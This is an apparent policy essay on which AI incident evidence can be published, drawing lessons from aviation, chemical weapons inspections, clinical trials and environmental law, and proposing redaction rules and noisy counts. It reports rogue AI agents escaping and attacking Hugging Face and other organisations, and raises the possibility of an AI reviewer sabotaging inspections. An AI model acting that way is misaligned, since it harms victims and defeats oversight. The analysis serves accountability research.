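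Users can supply some of the data testers lack by donating their own conversations. The WildChat project gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to record their conversations, and collected about a million. In a crisis, a patients' group could ask its members for the medical advice ChatGPT had given them and have examples the same day. But volunteers aren't typical users, so the examples could show that ChatGPT gave dangerous advice but not how often. Researchers would also need to check that nobody had edited the conversations.

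Incident databases help people spot patterns across companies, but they mostly collect what is already public. Freedom-of-information requests can uncover documents that governments hold. In 2025 *New Scientist* used one to obtain the questions that Britain's technology secretary had put to ChatGPT in his official role. Replies often take weeks, and the incident reports that California and New York hold are exempt from such requests.

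Researchers who collect data themselves risk losing their accounts or facing a lawsuit. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had scraped posts on the platform to study hate speech. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2024, but a smaller group might have given up before then. The threat is more serious for people who test AI models for dangerous behaviour, since they may have to break a developer's terms of use, for example by asking a chatbot to help write malware.

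A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects researchers who act in good faith. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers commit not to sue researchers who follow accepted rules for disclosing the faults they find, and not to suspend their accounts. To keep the commitment on accounts, developers need a way to tell researchers from criminals posing as researchers, and the paper suggests that universities or other independent bodies could vouch for applicants.

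The law gives researchers only partial protection. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to use the main federal hacking law to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts, and it may not cover studies of bias or medical advice. In the EU, the Commission's position on scraping works as a partial safe harbour, but only for public data from the largest services. No safe harbour would give researchers access to internal records that a developer chose to withhold.

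Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers make regulations requiring online services to give information to independent researchers who study online safety. Until those regulations exist, the act gives researchers no right to that information. The power applies to services covered by the Online Safety Act, including search engines and sites where users share content, so it could apply to chatbots that search the web. It was not written to give researchers access to a developer's internal tests.

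In the United States, the best-known proposal is the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which senators introduced in 2022 and again in 2023. It would have required platforms to supply data for research projects that the National Science Foundation, a federal research agency, had approved. Congress passed neither version. Both concerned social media, so a researcher who wanted records of an escaped AI agent would still have needed the developer's permission.

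## How other fields separate public from protected information

Aviation investigators, weapons inspectors, drug regulators and environmental authorities all handle evidence that someone wants to keep private. Each field has rules about who can see which evidence, and each has worked out a different part of the problem AI regulators now face.

### Aviation: a public report and private recordings

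The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the rules for accident investigations in Annex 13 to the main treaty on civil aviation. The country where an aircraft crashes normally runs the investigation. ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024) gives that country's investigators unrestricted access to the evidence and control of the wreckage. The investigation's only purpose is to prevent accidents, and any proceedings to assign blame must be separate.

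The manufacturer takes part in an aircraft accident investigation but doesn't run it. The countries where the aircraft was designed and built can each appoint a representative, and the companies that did the work can propose advisers. The advisers may examine the wreckage, attend the reading of the flight recorders and suggest questions for witnesses. They must hand over all the relevant information they have and can't reveal findings without permission.

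Before publication, the investigating country sends a draft to the other countries involved. ICAO recommends that the manufacturer receive one too, but the process doesn't let the manufacturer remove passages. The countries usually have 30 days to comment, or 60 if they ask for more time. The investigators must work the substance of a country's comments into the report or, if that country prefers, attach the comments at the end.

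The investigating country must publish the final report, within 12 months if possible. If it takes longer, the country must publish a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident. For accidents that attract great public attention, ICAO also recommends releasing facts in the first days and publishing a preliminary report within 30 days.

Some records stay protected even after the final report comes out, including cockpit voice recordings, witness statements, medical details and the investigators' opinions and drafts. Investigators can include parts of these records in the report only where they are needed for the analysis, and states must keep the cockpit audio from the public. ICAO reasons that people will stop speaking openly to investigators if others can use their words for purposes unrelated to safety.

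The protection has limits. If a court or a journalist asks for a protected record, an authority chosen by the state applies what ICAO calls a balancing test. It may release the record only if the case for doing so outweighs the likely harm to this investigation and later ones. For legal and disciplinary proceedings, ICAO's *Annex 13* (2020) adds a preliminary step, in which the authority must be satisfied that nobody can establish an important disputed fact without the record. The authority then considers factors such as:

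- why somebody made the record, and what the requester wants to do with it
- whether the person concerned consents
- whether a summary or an anonymised version would be enough
- whether anyone urgently needs it to prevent a serious risk to health or life
- whether it suggests gross negligence, wilful misconduct or criminal intent

Suppose a court is deciding whether an airline ignored a faulty engine. If the maintenance log shows that mechanics reported the fault, the court doesn't need the cockpit recording of the pilots' conversation. If the recording is the only evidence that anyone knew, the authority has to weigh the factors. It could let the judge hear the recording in a closed session without releasing it to the public. ICAO recommends that the authority write down its reasons so that they can inform later decisions.

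Much of this would suit AI. OpenAI set the limits of the outside investigation into the Hugging Face attack and could edit the report, whereas an aircraft manufacturer can only assist and comment. Protecting interviews would also help engineers who fear losing their jobs if they talk to a verifier.

Cockpit recordings are protected mainly because publishing them could discourage witnesses from talking. The transcripts of AI agents are similar records, but publishing them would not have that effect. A transcript might still contain customer data or a method of attack, which would justify removing those passages but not withholding the whole transcript.

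Staff messages are harder to classify. In its statement *Protection of all cockpit recordings*, the international pilots' federation, IFALPA, complains that Annex 13 doesn't define cockpit recordings, so each state decides what to protect. The federation wants any recording made in a cockpit to be protected. An equally broad rule for AI companies could protect every message about an incident, including those in which staff decided to ignore an alert.

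Aviation's timetable for final reports would suit AI less well. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so a report that arrives after a year can still prevent a crash. An AI developer may have replaced its model several times by then, so the 30-day preliminary report is a better example to follow. The small number of AI developers does not justify secrecy. Two companies build most of the world's large airliners, yet accident reports name the manufacturer and model in the title.

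Governments can have conflicts of interest too. In March 2026, ICAO announced changes to Annex 13 after some countries had ended investigations or handed them to other organisations, which delayed or prevented reports. The new guidance suggests that a country with a conflict of interest delegate the investigation to another country or invite observers. The changes apply from November 2028. A government would have a similar conflict if one of its agencies was running the AI system that failed.

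### Chemical weapons: managed access

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member country can demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member country, which has no right to refuse. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends the inspectors. They may need to enter a military base or a factory with trade secrets, so the treaty has detailed rules for protecting anything unrelated to chemical weapons.

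Suppose Country A suspects that an undeclared factory in Country B is making nerve agent. The treaty text, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets this timetable:

| Time limit | What happens |
|---|---|
| Within 1 hour of the request | The OPCW confirms that it has received A's request, which explains the suspicion and gives the size and type of the site; A can name the exact location later |
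| At least 12 hours before the inspectors land | B learns which site they will visit |
| Within 12 hours of landing | B starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| Within 24 hours of landing | B accepts the boundary that A requested or proposes another |
| Within 36 hours of landing | B brings the inspectors to the boundary, where they can watch the exits and take air and soil samples |
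| Within 108 hours of landing | B lets the inspectors inside |
| Up to 84 hours, unless B agrees to more | The inspectors examine the site |
| Within 72 hours of their return | The inspectors submit a preliminary report, which goes to both countries and the OPCW's Executive Council |
| Within 20 days of the inspection | B receives the draft final report and can point out confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons |

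Nobody from either country can be on the inspection team. A can send an observer, but B decides what the observer sees.

Inside the factory, B and the inspectors negotiate over each place under a system called managed access. If one building contained a secret but legal process for making pesticide, B could remove papers, log off computers and cover the equipment. It could also limit the analysis of samples to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists or their breakdown products. The inspectors would then learn whether there was nerve agent in the building but not how B makes its pesticide. B could also limit the inspectors to a certain number of rooms of their choice or, in exceptional cases, admit only one inspector.

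But if B hides the equipment or otherwise gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in another way. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. According to an article published by the Indian defence institute IDSA (2013), the inspected country has both a right and an obligation to demonstrate compliance. In their report, the inspectors must also assess how much B cooperated and whether they had enough access to do their job.

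This duty to offer an alternative would be the most useful part of the system for AI. Anthropic withholds legally privileged information from METR, and OpenAI put several subjects off limits in the Hugging Face investigation. Under managed access, each company would have to offer other evidence on the same question. A company that withheld its lawyers' analysis of an incident, for instance, might provide the network logs and let the verifier interview the engineers.

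Software might also limit what inspectors learn from code, as limited sampling does with chemicals. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests that an AI system could read a developer's code and tell inspectors only whether it had found prohibited research. The inspectors would need to know that every required review took place and that nobody had tricked the AI system. The system itself might even sabotage the review. Many technical methods for verifying AI agreements are years from ready, but Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspections of data centres can often replace them.

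The treaty's timetable works for chemical production because a factory can't easily remove its reactors in a few days, and chemicals leave residues. An AI developer could delete a log or copy a model to another country in much less than the 108 hours B has to give inspectors access, and monitoring the site's exits would not reveal it. An AI inspection would therefore need records that somebody outside the company had secured before the inspectors gave notice. Inspectors would also need an agreed list of signs that a model is dangerous. Chemists have a comparable list for their field, but AI researchers do not.

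According to Scher, no country has ever used its right to demand a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how the negotiations would go with a country that had something to hide. The system also gives the public little access, because the reports go to governments and the OPCW keeps the details of the suspected violation protected.

### Clinical trials: publication by default

Companies that want to sell a new medicine across the EU send reports of their clinical trials to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The agency publishes these reports under Policy 0070, adopted in 2014. Allen & Overy's *EMA issues revised guidance on the publication of clinical data* explains that the policy has two phases, the first for the companies' reports and the second for data on individual patients.

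A company can ask the European Medicines Agency (EMA) to redact commercially confidential information, but it must justify each redaction, and the agency decides. The trade publication Citeline's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA’s Clinical Data Publication Policy* reports that the agency has rejected most of these requests. It also cites an official at the drug company Janssen, who said the safest way to protect a secret is to leave it out of the report. If companies follow this advice, regulators may learn less. An AI law would have to specify what an incident report must contain, so that developers could not avoid publication by writing vaguely.

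Trial reports also describe patients, whom readers might recognise. The European Medicines Agency's *Anonymisation Report Form Instructions* (2024) require companies to reduce the risk of identification to "low or very low". For companies that measure this risk, the agency's *Analysis of clinical reports published in the context of Policy 0070* gives a threshold of 0.09, a 9% chance that somebody could match a record to the right person.

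Suppose a report describes a participant as a 43-year-old Portuguese woman with diabetes, and four participants fit that description. Someone who knows that a particular woman took part and fits the description has a one in four chance of picking her record. If *k* people look the same in the data, the risk is 1/*k*, so a threshold of 0.09 requires groups of about 11. The company might replace "43" with "40 to 49" and "Portuguese" with "southern European". If 15 participants fit the new description, the risk falls to about 0.07.

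The result depends on what the company assumes an attacker knows. A neighbour who remembers the week the woman went into hospital could narrow the group again. The agency found that companies used different methods and assumptions, so two reports with the same score might not be equally safe.

Many companies avoided the calculation. Parexel, which sells services to drug companies, says only one of the 11 sets of reports published in 2021 used a quantitative approach. Companies that skip the calculation usually judge the risk in words and black out more of the text, which makes the reports less useful to researchers. The European Medicines Agency's *Summary of changes to the External guidance* (2025) confirms that the agency prefers risk assessment because it keeps more of the data usable.

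The agency had put thousands of documents on its website by the time it published *Data anonymisation*, an account of a workshop on sharing trial data. But at the end of 2018 it suspended most publication during its Brexit move from London to Amsterdam. It made an exception for COVID-19 medicines and restarted the wider programme in September 2023. *Anonymisation Report Template* (Popescu, 2023), presented at a webinar that May, had explained a more structured form for companies. The second phase, which covers data on individual patients, does not appear to have begun. Publishing reports safely takes staff and money, and an agency under pressure can postpone it without changing the policy.

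AI regulators could copy the presumption that a report will become public unless the company justifies each redaction. They could also copy a newer rule that lets companies temporarily redact interim results from ongoing trials when early publication could spoil the experiment. Similarly, an AI developer might withhold the details of a security weakness until it had fixed it, with a date set for reconsidering the redaction.

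The 0.09 threshold would be useful for some data about users, such as a table of the ages and locations of people who received bad medical advice. It would work less well for full conversations, because people mention so many details about themselves that almost every conversation is unique. It would not work for dangerous technical information, because you can't count similar paragraphs to calculate the chance that one of them will help an attacker.

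By the same arithmetic, removing a developer's name from an incident report would hide little. If only five companies could have built the model, a reader guessing at random would be right 20% of the time, more than twice the threshold for patients. A description of the model would usually narrow the choice further. But companies don't have the right to privacy that patients have, so it would generally be more sensible to name the developer than to remove details until nobody could guess.

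The EMA also has leverage that AI regulators mostly lack. A drug company must submit its trial reports to get a medicine approved, while AI developers can usually release a model without approval. The EMA can publish more slowly because the approved medicine stays the same.

### Environmental information: secrets that companies cannot keep

The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty whose members are mostly in Europe and Central Asia, lets anyone ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason. The authority normally has a month to reply. It can refuse for reasons such as public security, privacy or commercial confidentiality, but it must interpret these exceptions narrowly. Under Article 4, it also cannot use the commercial exception to withhold information about emissions that is relevant to protecting the environment.

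The meaning of "emissions" became important when a Dutch bee-protection foundation asked the national pesticide authority for documents about products containing the insecticide imidacloprid. Bayer, which made the products, objected to the documents' release. A Dutch court referred the dispute to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in *Bayer CropScience* in 2016 under the EU directive that implements the convention.

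The court rejected the argument that emissions come only from industrial sites such as factories, because spraying a field also releases a substance into the environment. The rule therefore covers what people release, how much, when and where. It also covers studies of the effects, because the public needs them to check whether the authority assessed the product correctly. Laboratory results count too if the test reflected realistic use.

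The rule doesn't cover purely hypothetical emissions. The court's example was a test that uses a dose clearly above the maximum used in practice. A company can still ask an authority to keep such a study confidential, and the authority then has to weigh the company's interest against the public's.

An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers has effects outside the developer's premises, much as a sprayed pesticide does outside the factory. A similar rule for AI could stop a developer from claiming commercial confidentiality over which systems its agents entered, when, and what they changed. The rule could also cover tests of how a model behaves in ordinary use. Deciding which tests are realistic would be difficult, though, because people use a general-purpose model for almost anything, whereas a pesticide's label sets a maximum dose.

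A complete record of an AI attack might help somebody repeat it, and nobody can recall the record once others have copied it. Data on how much insecticide reached a river doesn't carry that risk. The convention's emissions rule in Article 4 overrides only commercial confidentiality, so an authority could still refuse to release working attack code for reasons of public security. Somebody independent would have to check that the danger was real, since a developer that could no longer claim commercial harm would have a reason to claim a security risk instead.

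A right to request information from public authorities is also of little use if the authorities don't have the information. Environmental regulators collect data through permits and product approvals, while AI developers keep most of their test records to themselves. An AI version of the rule would first have to require developers to report to the authorities.

If there is an imminent threat to health or the environment, the convention requires authorities to act without waiting for a request. They must immediately give the people who may be affected any information they have that could help those people protect themselves. In an AI crisis, a similar duty might mean telling hospitals which software to disconnect before anyone knows why it failed.

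### Who decides what stays secret

| Field | Who decides what to withhold | What limits that decision |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Investigators, and an authority chosen by the state for protected records | The final report must be public, and the authority must apply the balancing test |
| Chemical weapons | The inspected country, after negotiating with the inspectors | It must try to resolve the suspicion another way, and the inspectors report on its cooperation |
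| Clinical trials | The European Medicines Agency | Companies must justify each commercial redaction |
| Environment | The public authority that holds the information | Requesters can appeal, including to a court, and commercial secrecy cannot cover relevant emissions |

Chemical weapons inspections are the only case in which the party under suspicion has much control over what others see, and it must still offer something in place of what it withholds. In the AI investigations of 2026, developers usually decided what to redact, and their main obligation was to let investigators report that material had been redacted.

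Governments could easily adopt the exceptions from these fields without the duties that go with them. California exempts AI incident reports from public-records requests, much as aviation rules protect witness statements. Aviation rules also require a country that investigates a plane crash to publish an account of what happened, but California has no such requirement for AI incidents.

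## Deciding which AI data can be released

A developer might refuse to publish a log because it contains an attack method, a password, a patient's name or a clue to how the company trains its models. Each of these problems has a different remedy, so a regulator who lets the developer call the whole log "sensitive" can't tell which remedy applies.

### Four reasons for secrecy

Some details, such as working attack code or instructions for growing a dangerous virus, would help people cause harm. Removing names or rounding figures doesn't make these details safer, so the main remedy is to limit who sees them. Attack code may stop being dangerous once everyone has fixed the weakness it exploits, but instructions for growing the virus may remain dangerous forever.

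Other details, such as passwords, network maps and gaps in a monitoring tool, would help an attacker get past a particular system's defences. These are dangerous only until somebody changes the system, so the remedy is to repair the system by a set date and then publish the details.

Personal data is often safe to publish as totals or age ranges. The person it describes can also agree to its release. Without that agreement, a medical record may need protection for the rest of the patient's life.

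Publishing a trade secret hurts its owner's business but usually endangers nobody. A verifier can read it under a confidentiality agreement, and a law can require disclosure when the public's interest outweighs the company's, as the Aarhus Convention does for emissions. Trade secrets also lose their value as rivals make the same discoveries.

Official lists tend to mix these reasons together. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from a US agency that advises on technology policy, puts both trade secrets and a company's controls against misuse under the heading of security risks. One of its remedies, an interface that lets researchers test a system without seeing inside it, protects both. But a law that exempted "security" information from release, and defined it this broadly, would protect a company's market position as strongly as a hospital's passwords.

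Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives four grounds for redacting the company's regular reports on catastrophic risk: legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. It does not limit the company to these. Legal compliance includes contracts with third parties, so a developer could create a ground for redaction by signing a confidentiality agreement with a supplier. A regulator should ask what harm the agreement prevents.

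Whether data is "non-sensitive" depends as much on who receives it and when as on its content and form. On the day of an attack, publishing a stolen password would be dangerous, but sharing it with security staff helps them replace it. Once they have replaced it, anyone can see the old one. NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* similarly recommends disclosing information about AI systems in a form that suits its readers.

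### Five questions to ask before release

Whoever decides on a release could ask:

1. What harm would follow, to whom, and by what steps?
2. What would the release add to what people already know?
3. How long will the danger last?
4. Would a less revealing form serve the same purpose?
5. What would people be unable to check if the information stayed secret?

The answer to the opening question has to name a specific harm, and embarrassment doesn't count as one. The developer should be able to explain, in private if necessary, what a criminal would do with the information. Saying that criminals could exploit it is not enough, because that applies to almost any fact about a computer system.

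OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack shows why it matters whether people already know the information. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that the report omitted all the messages between agents that OpenAI's staff had shown at a security conference three weeks earlier. OpenAI may just have preferred a shorter report. But if it had claimed that the messages were too dangerous to publish, a regulator should have rejected the claim, because the conference audience had already seen them.

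OpenAI's report also left out the prompt that its researchers gave the agents. Companies can change the test's standard prompts, so readers couldn't check whether OpenAI's wording had encouraged the attack. This omission made OpenAI substantially less accountable. It is less clear what harm publishing the prompt would have done, though the prompt might have contained details of other tests.

Releasing data in a less revealing form can settle many disputes. Wijk and colleagues, the outside investigators of the same attack, called the unreleased model "HPIM", for "highly-persistent internal model", so that readers could follow its behaviour without learning OpenAI's name for it. They also paraphrased some of the agents' reasoning. Paraphrasing keeps the exact words from rivals, who might train their own models on them, but readers have to trust whoever wrote the paraphrase.

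A summary can also tell readers what kind of evidence exists and who has seen it, without revealing the evidence itself. In 2025, Anthropic wanted to withhold its reasons for thinking that its Opus 4 model was not dramatically more capable than an earlier one. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) recommended that Anthropic summarise them. In the final report, Anthropic disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of how much more "effective compute" (a measure that combines computing power with improvements in method) went into the new model. It did not publish the figure.

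### Harmless items in combination

Two facts can each be safe to release alone but dangerous together. According to Mandiner's *Újabb AI-modell szabadult el az interneten* (2026), a Hungarian news report, Anthropic said its models had broken into three organisations by basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, but it didn't name the organisations. The method alone was safe to publish because criminals already know about weak passwords. The names alone would also have given an attacker little to work with. With both, an attacker could have known where to try the method, unless the organisations had already fixed the problem.

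Privacy can be lost in the same way, when separate disclosures together identify someone. If an AI agent harmed one of 60,000 patients whose prescriptions a company manages, the developer might say that the patient is a woman, which leaves about 30,000 people. A regulator might add that she was taking a blood thinner, as one patient in 20 does, which leaves 1,500. If a hospital association then gives the date she was in hospital, and one in 100 of the remaining patients was in hospital that day, 15 are left. If a local newspaper names the hospital, one of 15 of similar size, only one person is likely to fit.

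In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by roughly 650,000 users, with numbers in place of their names. Reporters at *The New York Times* identified one user, a woman in Georgia, from her searches. AOL withdrew the file, but other people had already copied it.

As a precaution, everyone who holds part of an incident file could keep a shared list of what they have released and check each new item against it. The list would need to cover several jurisdictions, because California, New York and the European Commission might all hold reports on the same attack.

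Facts that are harmless on their own can reveal something sensitive when combined. Intelligence agencies call this the "mosaic" problem and have used it to justify withholding very ordinary facts. Because almost any fact could be part of such a combination, a developer that relies on this argument should have to tell the regulator which other facts it has in mind and what they would reveal together.

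### Sorting one incident file

The hypothetical March 2027 attack on the company that manages hospital prescriptions can serve as an example. By 1 April, the developer has stopped its agents and the company has replaced the stolen passwords, but some hospitals still use a version of the company's software with the weakness the agents exploited.

A regulator sorts the file into public, restricted and sealed items. Only named investigators and the people making repairs can see sealed items without an order from the regulator or a court.

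| Item | Decision on 1 April 2027 | Reason | Review date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Public, to the nearest hour | It shows how long staff took to react and gives attackers very little help | 1 May 2027, to add new findings |
| Model name | Public if the model is on sale; otherwise a label, and the names of any released models based on it | Customers need to know whether they rely on it | 1 July 2027, or on release if sooner |
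| Number of victims | Public: one company and one patient | It shows the scale of the harm and doesn't identify the patient by itself | 1 May 2027, in case hospitals find more |
| Name of the company attacked | Restricted to hospitals that use its software | They must check their prescriptions, but publication would direct attackers to an open weakness | 15 April 2027 |
| Notification dates | Public | They show whether the developer warned people promptly | 1 May 2027, to add later notices |
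| Agent transcripts | Restricted to verifiers and vetted researchers, with public excerpts | They show why the agents acted, but contain attack steps and patients' details | 1 July 2027 |
| Vulnerability details | Sealed | Anyone who has them could attack a hospital that hasn't updated its software | 15 April 2027, then every 30 days |
| Patient and user data | Sealed, with safe totals made public | Medical details can identify people and harm them for life | 1 October 2027, to delete whatever investigators no longer need |
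| Training methods | Restricted to verifiers, with a public summary of any link to the attack | They are trade secrets but may explain the cause | 1 April 2028 |
| Staff messages about alerts | Restricted to verifiers, with times and job titles made public | They show who knew what, but could expose junior staff to abuse | 1 October 2027 |

The hardest decision in the table is whether to release the company's name. Patients would like to know whether their hospital uses the software, and two weeks is a long time to wait. But the hospitals can check their own records and warn patients directly, so withholding the name does less harm than it first appears. If a newspaper discovered the name on 5 April, restricting it would achieve almost nothing, and the regulator should confirm it and urge hospitals to update the software that day.

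The injured patient also has a right to know what the agents did to her prescription. The need to protect her privacy from strangers doesn't justify withholding her own record from her.

If a few hospitals are still running the old software on 15 April, the regulator could publish a general description of the weakness and keep the attack code sealed for another 30 days. Setting a review date means somebody has to justify the secrecy again with current facts, though it doesn't guarantee release.

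The regulator also needs a rule for what happens to data if nobody carries out the review. Attack code and medical records should stay closed, because releasing them could do serious, irreversible harm. Training methods and staff messages could become public automatically, with names removed, unless the developer applied for an extension. Without automatic release, a developer could keep them secret by doing nothing.

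### Adding noise to a count

Totals are usually safer to release than individual records, but they can still reveal information about one person. If a regulator reports 12 harmed chatbot users on Monday and 13 on Tuesday, somebody who knows that a particular woman filed the only report in between can conclude that the chatbot harmed her.

Differential privacy is a mathematical way to prevent this. The regulator adds a random number, called noise, to the true count before publishing it. The range of likely results is then almost the same whether or not any one person filed a report.

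A number called epsilon (ε) limits how much including the woman's report can change the probability of any result. The probability with her report can be at most e^ε times the probability without it, and vice versa. At ε = 0.5, that factor is about 1.65. A smaller epsilon gives people more privacy but makes the count less accurate.

If each person can contribute only one incident, adding or removing a person changes the count by at most 1. The regulator can then draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero, with a scale of 1/ε = 2. The chance that the noise shifts the count by more than *t* in either direction is e^(−*t*/2). The chance of a shift of more than 6 is therefore e^(−3), or about 5%.

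| True count | Range that contains 95% of published figures | What readers can learn |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 294 to 306 | The total, to within about 2% |
| 3 | −3 to 9 | Very little; the true count could easily be zero |

The noise therefore leaves a count of 300 usable but makes a count of 3 unreliable. If the true count were 3, the published figure would fall below zero about 11% of the time.

The noise also has to increase with the number of reports one person can file. If one person could file five reports, the scale would have to rise from 2 to 10. Publishing the same count repeatedly with fresh noise weakens the protection too. If the regulator did this every week for a year, anyone could average the 52 figures and get very close to the true count. The regulator should add noise once and reuse the resulting figure.

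Differential privacy would work well for reporting how many thousands of people received bad medical advice from a chatbot, but poorly for reporting how often a developer's agents escaped, because that number would probably be small and the public has good reason to want the exact figure.

Adding noise to a total hides individual contributors, but it doesn't protect trade secrets or dangerous methods. Attack code isn't a total of many people's data, so no amount of noise would make it safe to release and still useful. The noise is also designed to leave the total nearly unchanged, so it wouldn't hide a total that is itself secret, such as a company's number of customers.

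Other privacy technologies can protect more than counts. OpenMined, which promotes its own software of this kind, argues that these technologies let an auditor answer specific questions about an AI system without exposing the underlying data. That would work for a question like "How many agents sent data outside the network after 15:00?" but less well for an investigator who needs to read the transcripts to find out what to ask.

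### Harm from disclosure and from secrecy

The case for secrecy is strongest where publication could help an attacker, who needs only one unpatched system. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools believed to come from the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had released a patch for the main weakness a month earlier, but in May the WannaCry ransomware used one of the tools to spread through unpatched computers. A weakness may therefore need to stay secret until most people have installed the patch, which can be long after its release.

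No published report on an AI incident appears to have done comparable damage. This is weak evidence that such reports are safe, since few have contained anything an attacker could use. Hugging Face's account of the July attack is a partial exception. It included code and evidence from the company's systems, according to Forlini, while OpenAI's account contained no code. Hugging Face had the most to lose from a second attack and presumably knew which weaknesses it had closed, so its decision to publish these details suggests that companies can include technical evidence in incident reports without taking reckless risks.

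There is also a strong case for openness, because the people who decide what to keep secret are often those the information would embarrass. In 1948 an American bomber crashed while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board sued the government. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, citing national security, and in 1953 the Supreme Court accepted this without reading the report. The report, declassified decades later, described maintenance failures and gave no details of the secret equipment. A federal appeals court refused to reopen the case in 2005, partly because details about the aircraft itself might have been sensitive at the time. Even so, a judge who had read the report in 1953 might have been able to release the maintenance findings and withhold the rest.

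The evidence of over-redaction in AI is less clear. METR concluded in 2025 that Anthropic's redactions were small and justified on balance. The redacted material included how the company filtered its training data and how its models differed. Sato, a METR employee, listed what METR left out of its public evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5: details of a checklist on which OpenAI confirmed certain facts, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He said the omissions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone.

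METR had seen the missing material in both cases, so its opinion carries more weight than an outsider's guess, although METR depends on developers for future access. Anthropic's redactions to METR's October 2026 assessment were much heavier. Anthropic may have had an honest reason for every cut. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*) that the information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. Where the two overlap, a rule that always protects trade secrets will hide the most important evidence, even if nobody abuses the rule.

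### Who should decide

| Who decides | Why they might withhold too much | Why they might withhold too little |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | To avoid embarrassment, lawsuits and help to rivals | To shift blame, it may reveal a victim's or supplier's mistakes |
| Regulator | Officials take the blame for a harmful leak, and may have missed warnings themselves | Ministers may want to look open, and staff may not recognise a dangerous technical detail |
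| Court | Judges tend to defer to claims about security | Judges see one dispute at a time and may miss how documents combine |
| Independent reviewer | It may want the developer to invite it back | A striking disclosure brings attention and donations |

The developer should propose the redactions because it knows most about the dangers of releasing a document, but it also has the most obvious reasons to propose too many. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this problem by committing the company to disclose every redaction in the public version of a risk report and to try to give a brief reason for each. An outside reviewer can then assess whether those reasons are sound, whether the redactions balance the company's interests against the public's, and whether they hide anything relevant to the reviewer's disagreements with the report.

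But GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic must arrange this review only when the model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and Anthropic itself judges the report to be "significantly redacted". By the company's definition, that means readers of the public version couldn't meaningfully assess whether they agree with the report's conclusions. The people who approve the redactions therefore also help decide whether an outsider must check them.

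Anthropic's redactions are subject to some safeguards. At least 200 employees receive the full report and can object, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can request a review. Anthropic has also shown METR full or fuller versions of several reports. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), for example, drew on five passages that the public could not read. Reviewers can criticise redactions, but they have no power to reverse them.

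A regulator could reverse a redaction if it had technical advice from someone who had read the original. The developer would mark each proposed redaction with one of the four reasons, an independent reviewer would comment, and the regulator would decide. Either the developer or a member of the public could appeal to a court, where a judge should read the disputed passage before ruling. This would be slower than letting the developer decide. The regulator would also still have its own failures to hide, so the public needs a right of appeal too.

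The regulator could also share findings with selected recipients without publishing them. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that an organisation using a model should receive the findings about its own system, without the developer's trade secrets, and that standards bodies and policymakers should receive anonymised information about recurring failures. Under their proposal, a verifier who mishandled confidential material would lose its licence. They also say that companies must not be able to use confidentiality to suppress important findings.

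This procedure is too slow for the first hours of a crisis, so the regulator should be able to issue urgent warnings, like those the Aarhus Convention requires, and let the developer object afterwards. Most other items can wait a few days.
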